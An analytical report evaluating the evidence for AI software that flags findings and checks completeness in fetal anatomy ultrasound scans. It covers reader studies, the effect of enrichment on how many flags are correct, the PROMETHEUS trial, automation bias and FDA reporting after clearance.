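Half of the 200 exams contained a suspicious finding. On average, readers found 78 of these 100 abnormal exams without the software and about 94 with it, while false alarms among the 100 normal exams fell from 24 to 3. The unaided readers did better than those in Sonio's study, probably in part because they could watch the heart beat and compare several views. EchoScan's improvement is more convincing than Sonio's because its readers started from a higher level, but the tasks were too different to rank the products.

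In a conference abstract in *Poster Session 3* (2026), Spiegelman, Lam-Rachlin and colleagues report that readers aided by BrightHeart's software did equally well whatever the mother's BMI, with an AUC of 0.963 below a BMI of 25 and 0.996 at 35 or above. But BrightHeart selected only exams with interpretable heart views, which larger women are the least likely to have. The result therefore supports only the claim that the software works for larger women when their images are good.

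In the separate bench test, BrightHeart ran the software on 877 exams from 11 centres, of which an expert panel judged 311 suspicious, according to Zelop and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Fetal Ultrasound Findings Concerning for Major Congenital Heart Defects*. Sensitivity and specificity were both 97.7 per cent when inconclusive results were counted as negative, and 98.7 and 96.3 per cent when they were counted as positive. Hodson reports that BrightHeart quoted the higher sensitivity and the higher specificity, 98.7 and 97.7 per cent, when it announced European marketing clearance in June 2026. Those figures are legitimate for conclusive exams alone, as the company specified, but a clinic also has to deal with inconclusive ones.

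The FDA has since cleared two more versions of EchoScan based on the original reader study of 14 physicians. Version 1.1 has the same algorithm and an optional web display, according to the summary the FDA published in May 2025. Innolitics's copy of the version 1.2 summary, from December 2025, gives the same reader results.

### Enrichment

A third of the images in Sonio's reader study showed an abnormal finding, a far higher share than in any ordinary clinic. Researchers call this enrichment, and it reduces the number of images each reader must assess. If 1 image in 1,000 showed a finding, each reader would need to assess 250,000 images to see 250 abnormal ones. At 40 seconds each, one unaided session would take about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

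Enrichment makes the software's flags look far more reliable than they would be in practice. Among the 750 images, software with Sonio's bench-test rates would correctly flag about 233 of the 250 abnormal ones and wrongly flag about 46 of the 500 normal ones. About 84 per cent of its flags would be correct:

233 ÷ (233 + 46) ≈ 0.84

Now suppose that the same software checks 100,000 images, of which 1 in 1,000 shows a finding. It would correctly flag about 93 of the 100 abnormal images, but it would also flag 9.2 per cent of the 99,900 normal ones, or about 9,191. Only about 1 per cent of the flags would be correct:

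93 ÷ (93 + 9,191) ≈ 0.01

The software is equally accurate in both examples, and only the rarity of the findings has changed.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate depends on the finding. For heart defects of all kinds, the review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Echocardiographic Image-Analysis for the Diagnosis of Fetal Congenital Heart Disease* gives about 0.8 per cent, or 8 in 1,000. That is a generous rate for flagging software, because many heart defects are small and cause none of the findings on either company's list. The table shows the share of flags that would be correct at each rate, counting images for Sonio and whole exams for EchoScan, with EchoScan's inconclusive exams as negative:

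| Share of cases with a finding | Correct flags, Sonio Suspect | Correct flags, Fetal EchoScan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 84% | 96% |
| 8 in 1,000 | 8% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 4% |

EchoScan does better because its specificity is higher, and the gap is wider than it looks in the table. Sonio's specificity applies to one finding in one image, but a scan gives the software several chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the scan of a healthy fetus contains one image for each finding on Sonio's list except an absent corpus callosum, which the software checks only if the physician labels the plane by hand. About 47 per cent of such scans would have at least one false flag if errors were independent, and 18.5 per cent would if errors overlapped as much as possible. EchoScan's false-alarm rate of 2.3 to 3.7 per cent is for the whole exam.

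Performance in a clinic may be better or worse than in these studies. Sonio enriched its test collection with exams of fetuses with a confirmed diagnosis, so some of the "normal" images may have come from abnormal fetuses and been unusually hard to classify. In routine use at one centre, EchoScan flagged 4.8 per cent of exams without heart abnormalities before staff could see the flags and 1.5 per cent afterwards, according to another abstract in *Poster Session 3*. Even at 1.5 per cent, only about 6 per cent of flags would be correct if 1 fetus in 1,000 had a finding.

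### False alarms and the physician's review

If a physician accepts a false flag about the great vessels, the woman will probably need a fetal echocardiogram, a detailed heart scan by a specialist. She may wait days or weeks for it, believing her baby has a serious heart defect. A flag about the brain can lead to an MRI, and some findings lead doctors to offer amniocentesis, which carries a small risk of miscarriage. The anatomy scan is done around the middle of pregnancy, and some jurisdictions restrict termination soon afterwards, which makes the wait harder.

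The companies reply that a flag is not a diagnosis. A physician reviews each one, and under Sonio's indications for use, decisions about patient care should not be based solely on the software. Many false flags should be easy to dismiss, for example when the stomach is plainly visible in the next image. The reader studies partly support this reply, since physicians raised fewer false alarms with the software than without it. In EchoScan's case, the number fell from 24 to 3 per 100 normal exams.

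However, the unaided readers in these studies raised far more false alarms than clinicians do in practice. Their specificity was 76 to 81 per cent, while Cochrane estimates 99.8 per cent for a routine anatomy scan. The two are not fully comparable, because Cochrane counts final diagnoses, after any repeat scans. But if physicians in clinics behaved like Sonio's unaided readers, and 1 image in 1,000 showed a finding, more than 99 per cent of their alarms would be false. Software that reduced false alarms from such a high starting point might not reduce them in a clinic, where there are far fewer, and could add some.

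Physicians' review is also a limited safeguard if they accept seven in ten false flags, as Sonio's readers did. They might be more sceptical in a clinic, where they would soon learn that nearly every flag is false. That would protect healthy fetuses, but physicians may then dismiss a correct flag too, which is also a risk with frequent red marks in BioticsAI's software.

The FDA addressed a related argument when it refused Harrison.ai's petition. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists readily notice changes in the software that affect its safety, because they look at the images themselves. The agency replied, Carey reports, that the software's output may lead to a misdiagnosis before the patient's true condition is known. It gave the example of mammography, in which a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell a correct flag from a false one. Flags are easier to check in ultrasound, because the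 sonographer can scan again while the woman is still in the room.

### What tests on stored images leave out

The two studies are good evidence that physicians are more likely to recognise certain findings in an adequate stored image when software points them out. The improvements were large and appeared for all eight findings in each study, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

In both studies, experts set the correct answers by majority vote after looking at the images. Sonio's panel judged each image without knowing the eventual diagnosis, so a fetus with a serious defect that did not show in the image counted as normal. High sensitivity in such a study means that readers agreed with the experts about the images, which does not establish whether the fetus had a malformation.

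In the Dutch study of missed heart defects, the defect was visible but unrecognised in 31 per cent of the missed cases. These are the cases that flagging software could most plausibly catch. If it caught them all, detection in that study would rise from 49 to about 65 per cent. In most of the other missed cases, the imaging planes were absent or poor, so a warning about the stored images would come too late or not at all.

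The short lists of findings limit the benefit further. Neither product's list includes spina bifida, cleft lip or missing limbs. The lists cover diaphragmatic hernia only partly, because Sonio's software may flag a stomach out of its usual place but not the hernia itself. A physician could also give less attention to everything outside the list once the software has reported nothing suspicious. Sonio's readers could report other abnormalities, but the analysis included only the eight findings, so it could not detect such an effect.

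Physicians also behave differently when they know that researchers are testing them. A reader who sees an abnormality in every third image comes to expect one, and a false alarm in a study does not frighten a patient. Morisset and colleagues note that enrichment does not affect sensitivity or specificity, which is true of software with a fixed cut-off, but physicians can change their cut-off. On an ordinary day, a physician may read dozens of normal scans in a row, so both the miss rate without the software and the response to its flags could be quite different.

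A reader study of this kind would be a poor test of BioticsAI's completeness check, because a physician reading stored images cannot go back and capture a missing plane. To measure how much the check helps, researchers have to observe sonographers during real examinations.

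## Trials and clinical use: what happens during real scans

Only a few studies have followed sonographers who used AI while scanning patients, and none tested BioticsAI's software. The strongest is *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)* (Day, Matthew and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by a group at King's College London. It compared scans with and without software that, like BioticsAI's, recognises planes. The literature search reported in the paper's preprint found 33 relevant papers, only one of which had tested AI live with sonographers.

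### The London trial

In PROMETHEUS, a computer attached to the ultrasound machine received the live video. The software saved images of 13 standard planes and took four measurements of the head, abdomen and thigh bone. A tablet showed the sonographer how many images of each plane the software had saved. After the scan, the sonographer saw one suggested image per plane and could swap it for any of eight others. The software did not look for malformations, so the sonographer still had to spot them.

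The researchers recruited 58 sonographers, half of them doctors, and 78 pregnant women, 26 of whom were carrying a fetus with a known heart defect. On each study day, two sonographers each scanned the same group of up to three women. One of the two, chosen at random, used the software, so every woman had one scan with it and one without. The sonographers did not know which fetuses had a defect, or that the trial was about the heart.

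| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Heart defects detected | 21 of 26 (80.8%) | 20 of 26 (76.9%) |
| False alarms about the heart | 0 of 52 | 4 of 52 |
| Median scan time | 11.4 minutes | 19.7 minutes |
| Median time to write the report | 3.9 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Median mental workload score (lower is easier) | 35 | 46.5 |

The scans were much shorter with the software, and sonographers found them less demanding. Detection with and without the software differed by one fetus. The confidence interval runs from 19 percentage points worse with the software to 27 points better, so the trial was far too small to show whether the software helps sonographers find more heart defects.

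Day and colleagues set out to show only that detection with AI was not worse by 25 percentage points or more. This standard is loose, because if unaided sonographers found 80 of 100 heart defects, a method that found 56 would still fall within the margin. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed smaller differences that matter to patients.

The detection rates in the paper's abstract are higher, at 88.9 per cent with AI and 81.5 per cent without, because they include malformations of every kind. This wider count adds three detections to the AI-assisted scans, but only two fetuses in the trial had a malformation outside the heart. In three fetuses with heart defects, sonographers using AI suspected another problem, such as a club foot, that the fetus did not have. At least one of these false suspicions probably counted as a detection even though the sonographer had missed the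 heart defect.

The trial also differed from routine screening. A third of the fetuses had a heart defect, and the sonographers knew a malformation might be present. The women were about 25 weeks pregnant on average, several weeks later than at a usual anatomy scan, so the fetal hearts were larger. Other clinicians had already diagnosed every defect, so the trial did not include defects that screening misses.

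Experts who did not know how each image had been saved initially rated image quality lower for the AI-assisted scans. The researchers then used a newer model to pick better images from the same recordings, which closed the gap for many planes but not all. The software had therefore captured good images but suggested the wrong ones. BioticsAI's software, which picks images by confidence score, could have the same problem.

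### Minutes saved, and the company's eight

The same group had earlier run a pilot with 23 women whose routine scans had been normal. Matthew, Skelton and colleagues (2021) report in *Exploring a new paradigm for the fetal anomaly ultrasound scan* that AI shortened the average scan from 21.9 minutes to 14.3. Only two sonographers took part, and both co-wrote the paper.

The faster scans were less complete. The pilot's software saved a satisfactory image of 73 per cent of the 13 planes, compared with 98 per cent when the sonographers saved images by hand. The software's rate was higher, at 93 per cent, for the four planes used for measurements and the back of the brain. A display marked each plane green, amber or red during the scan, and the sonographers could try up to three times to capture it.

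Most of the time saved probably came from not having to pause the scan. In a manual scan, the sonographer freezes the image, places markers, measures, saves, and then resumes scanning. In a subgroup of the pilot's manual scans, the screen was frozen for an average of 7.8 minutes, almost exactly the time that AI saved.

Routine clinics may save less time. Matthew and colleagues analysed 782 recordings of ordinary anatomy scans and found that the screen was frozen for about 19.5 per cent of the time, or about four minutes of a 20-minute scan. That is half the share in the pilot. One likely reason is that both London studies asked sonographers working by hand to take every measurement three times, whereas many clinics take each measurement once.

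BioticsAI claims its software saves eight minutes per patient, according to Iraola Iribarren. This looks similar to the London results, but the company says the saving is in documentation. Its users still freeze and save each image themselves, so they would not get the saving that the London researchers measured.

| | Time saved on scanning | Time saved on reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot (Matthew and colleagues) | 7.6 minutes | No significant difference |
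| PROMETHEUS (Day and colleagues) | 9.3 minutes on average | No significant difference |
| BioticsAI's claim (Iraola Iribarren) | None claimed | 8 minutes |

Neither London study found that AI saved time on reporting, the step where BioticsAI claims a saving. In PROMETHEUS, the unaided report took a median of four minutes, so software could not have saved eight minutes on a typical report. The comparison is not entirely fair to BioticsAI, because the trial used its own online form and the time for AI-assisted reports included looking through the suggested images. Reports may take longer elsewhere, since Bustami put the time at up to 15 minutes. But Iraola Iribarren cites no study for the eight-minute figure and the FDA documents contain no data on time, so the claim remains unsupported.

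In the survey *Artificial Intelligence as an Add‐On Instrument in Fetal Ultrasound*, 56 per cent of sonographers thought that AI could shorten scans, but only 39 per cent expected it to reduce their workload. A clinic can use the time saved to let sonographers spend longer with each woman, or to book more women.

### Do prompts make scans more complete?

The closest published test of a live completeness check comes from a New York centre that introduced BrightHeart's software in stages. In an abstract in *Poster Session 3*, researchers compared 1,449 anatomy scans from before and after the change. At first, 59.5 per cent of scans contained all the required heart views. Two months after the software began showing sonographers, during the scan, which views they still needed, the share was 91.0 per cent. The average scan took about as long as before.

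That is a large change, and it supports the idea that prompts affect what sonographers record. However, a scan was "complete" only if it included at least two seconds of video of the four-chamber view and of each outflow tract, so a perfect one-second clip did not count. Some of the improvement may have come from sonographers holding the probe still slightly longer, which gives the physician more to look at but is less valuable than capturing a view that would otherwise be missing. The study also had no comparison group over the same period, so training or new staff could have contributed.

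BioticsAI's users might see a smaller effect, because its software checks only one heart plane individually and some clinics may not send their images until after the scan.

The abstract does not report whether the clinic found more heart defects, and the study was too small to determine this. Mount Sinai (2025) quotes a rate of 1 severe defect in 500 newborns, so 1,449 pregnancies would include about three.

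Recordings from PROMETHEUS also suggest that automatic capture can fill gaps left by manual saving. *Video Clip Extraction From Fetal Ultrasound Scans Using Artificial Intelligence* (Day, Venturini and colleagues, 2025) compared video clips saved by the software with still images saved by sonographers for 48 of the fetuses. Seven of the manual sets had no image of the three-vessel and trachea view, while the software saved at least one clip of every heart plane in every scan. The comparison relies on the software's own labels, so a few clips may not show the labelled plane.

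### Detection in routine care

The New York doctors also studied BrightHeart's abnormality flags in daily use, analysing 1,253 consecutive pregnancies over seven months (Lam-Rachlin, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *Oral Concurrent Session 6*). The software flagged all four fetuses with a severe heart defect and both fetuses with another serious abnormality affecting the heart. It also raised about 40 false alarms, so roughly one flag in eight was for one of these six fetuses.

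The result of four out of four is encouraging, but the true detection rate could be as low as about 40 per cent. The researchers took the correct diagnoses from clinical reports and any available follow-up. If the physician and the software both missed a defect and nobody reported it later, the researchers counted the fetus as healthy. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have found the same defects without the software. They may well have, since specialists in maternal-fetal medicine reviewed every scan in person.

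A trial now under way in England should provide much better evidence. It aims to enroll 9,566 women, according to its entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *Fetal ultrasound randomised trial of AI-assisted workflow for anomaly detection* (2026). Half will have an ordinary anatomy scan and half will have one assisted by software from the company Fraiya. The two main outcomes are scan time and the share of anomalies detected, which the researchers will check against specialists' findings and diagnoses after birth. The trial excludes women whose fetus has a known anomaly, so it resembles real screening much more closely than PROMETHEUS did. It began enrolling women in April 2026 and is due to finish in June 2027.

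Even this trial may be too small to detect a modest benefit. At the rate in Cochrane's example, each half of the trial would include about 85 fetuses with a structural anomaly. If ordinary scans find 50.5 per cent of them, the trial has an 80 per cent chance of showing an improvement only if detection in the AI group reaches about 71 per cent. To have the same chance of showing a rise of ten percentage points, researchers would need about 43,000 women.

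A positive result would also be hard to attribute to the completeness check, because women in the AI group get a second review of their scan too. That review alone could have a large effect. Day, Venturini and colleagues showed their 48 sets of video clips to five heart experts. Adding the experts' opinions to the original manual scan raised sensitivity from 79.2 to 97.5 per cent but lowered specificity from 91.7 to 76.7 per cent, and each review took an expert nearly four minutes. A hospital that bought only a completeness check would not get the extra detection or the extra false alarms.

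### When the screen shows green

A completeness check could also make detection worse if sonographers look less carefully once the software has marked every plane green. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions and overlook signs that they are wrong. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, notes that no experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during live scans. The best evidence comes from other kinds of imaging.

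In a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 breast images with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

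According to Elnaeem, these radiologists were also more likely to accept a wrong suggestion if it made a finding look harmless. A wrong green mark is reassuring in the same way. But a sonographer, unlike a radiologist reading a stored mammogram, can move the probe and look again. Checking whether a picture shows a cerebellum is also much easier than judging a breast lesion. The size of the effect in the mammography study is therefore a poor estimate of the effect in an anatomy scan.

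The closest ultrasound evidence is Sonio's reader study, in which physicians agreed with about 70 per cent of the software's misses. However, they were reviewing stored images, and the software flagged abnormalities rather than marking completeness.

The PROMETHEUS results are less reassuring about automation bias than Day and colleagues say. The software offered no diagnosis for a sonographer to accept, and the trial could not rule out a substantial drop in detection. Its listed outcomes also did not include how often sonographers kept an image that the software had labelled wrongly.

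Researchers could test this by programming the software to show green for a plane that the sonographer has not captured, then counting how many sonographers notice before they finish. A second sonographer could repeat each scan so that no woman leaves with an incomplete examination.

Over several years, sonographers might also lose the skills they need to notice the software's mistakes, or trainees might never learn them. Elnaeem found no direct evidence that this has happened in ultrasound. Her proposed safeguards include teaching trainees to scan unaided before they use AI and periodically testing qualified staff with the software switched off.

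### Which hospitals use it

A web search found no named hospitals using BioticsAI's software, so it is unclear how much it is used as of late 2026, including in the Australian hospitals that Startmate mentioned.

BrightHeart's progress is easier to trace. In December 2025, Mount Sinai announced that Carnegie Imaging for Women, an affiliated centre with three Manhattan locations, had become the first in New York City to use the company's software. Doctors from Mount Sinai and Carnegie wrote both abstracts on its clinical use, so the evidence from live scans comes from one group of enthusiastic early users.

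Mount Sinai's announcement also overstates what the doctors had shown. It says AI raised their detection of suspicious findings to more than 97 per cent, but in the reader study, which BrightHeart funded, physicians using the software had a sensitivity of 93.5 per cent. The higher figure may be their AUC of 0.974, or the 97.7 per cent sensitivity of the software alone. The announcement gives no results for Carnegie's own patients.

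Other companies have announced that their products are available, which is weaker evidence of use. GE HealthCare (2026) began offering Diagnoly's Fetoly in the United States and Europe through its online store for Voluson ultrasound machines. Fetoly therefore competes directly with BioticsAI for customers. In June 2026, Canon Medical Systems Europe (2026) announced that it would introduce Fraiya's software alongside its own machines, a year before the English trial is due to finish.

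### What the FDA requires after clearance

A company that receives a 510(k) clearance does not normally have to show afterwards that its device benefits patients. The FDA can order follow-up studies of certain devices, but for most it relies on reports of problems.

Under 21 CFR Part 803, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. User mistakes count too, including a clinician's failure to catch an error. Under Part 806, the manufacturer must report corrections or withdrawals that it makes to reduce a risk to health.

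Hospitals have to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Physicians' offices, where many American women have their scans, don't have to report either, although their staff can do so voluntarily.

This reporting system works best when a device fails visibly. If BioticsAI's service stopped working in the middle of a clinic, everyone would notice, but a missed malformation may go unreported. Suppose the software shows green for the heart, the sonographer moves on, and the baby is born four months later with transposition of the great arteries. The delay in treatment could be a serious injury that the company would have to report. But the doctors who treat the baby may work at another hospital and not know that the clinic used AI. Even if they do know, they have little reason to suspect the software, because scans without it also miss many such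 defects.

A rise in missed cases might also go unnoticed. At Cochrane's rates, a hospital that performs 5,000 anatomy scans a year would miss about 44 structural anomalies. Chance alone could easily make that number 35 one year and 55 the next, so the totals would not reveal four extra misses a year caused by over-reliance on the software. A lack of reports in the FDA's public database of adverse events would therefore be weak evidence that the software is safe.

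Hospitals could learn more by linking each scan to the baby's records after birth. They would need to keep the software's original marks as well as the clinician's corrections. For every malformation a scan missed, they could then check whether the software had shown green for the relevant plane and whether the stored image really showed that plane.
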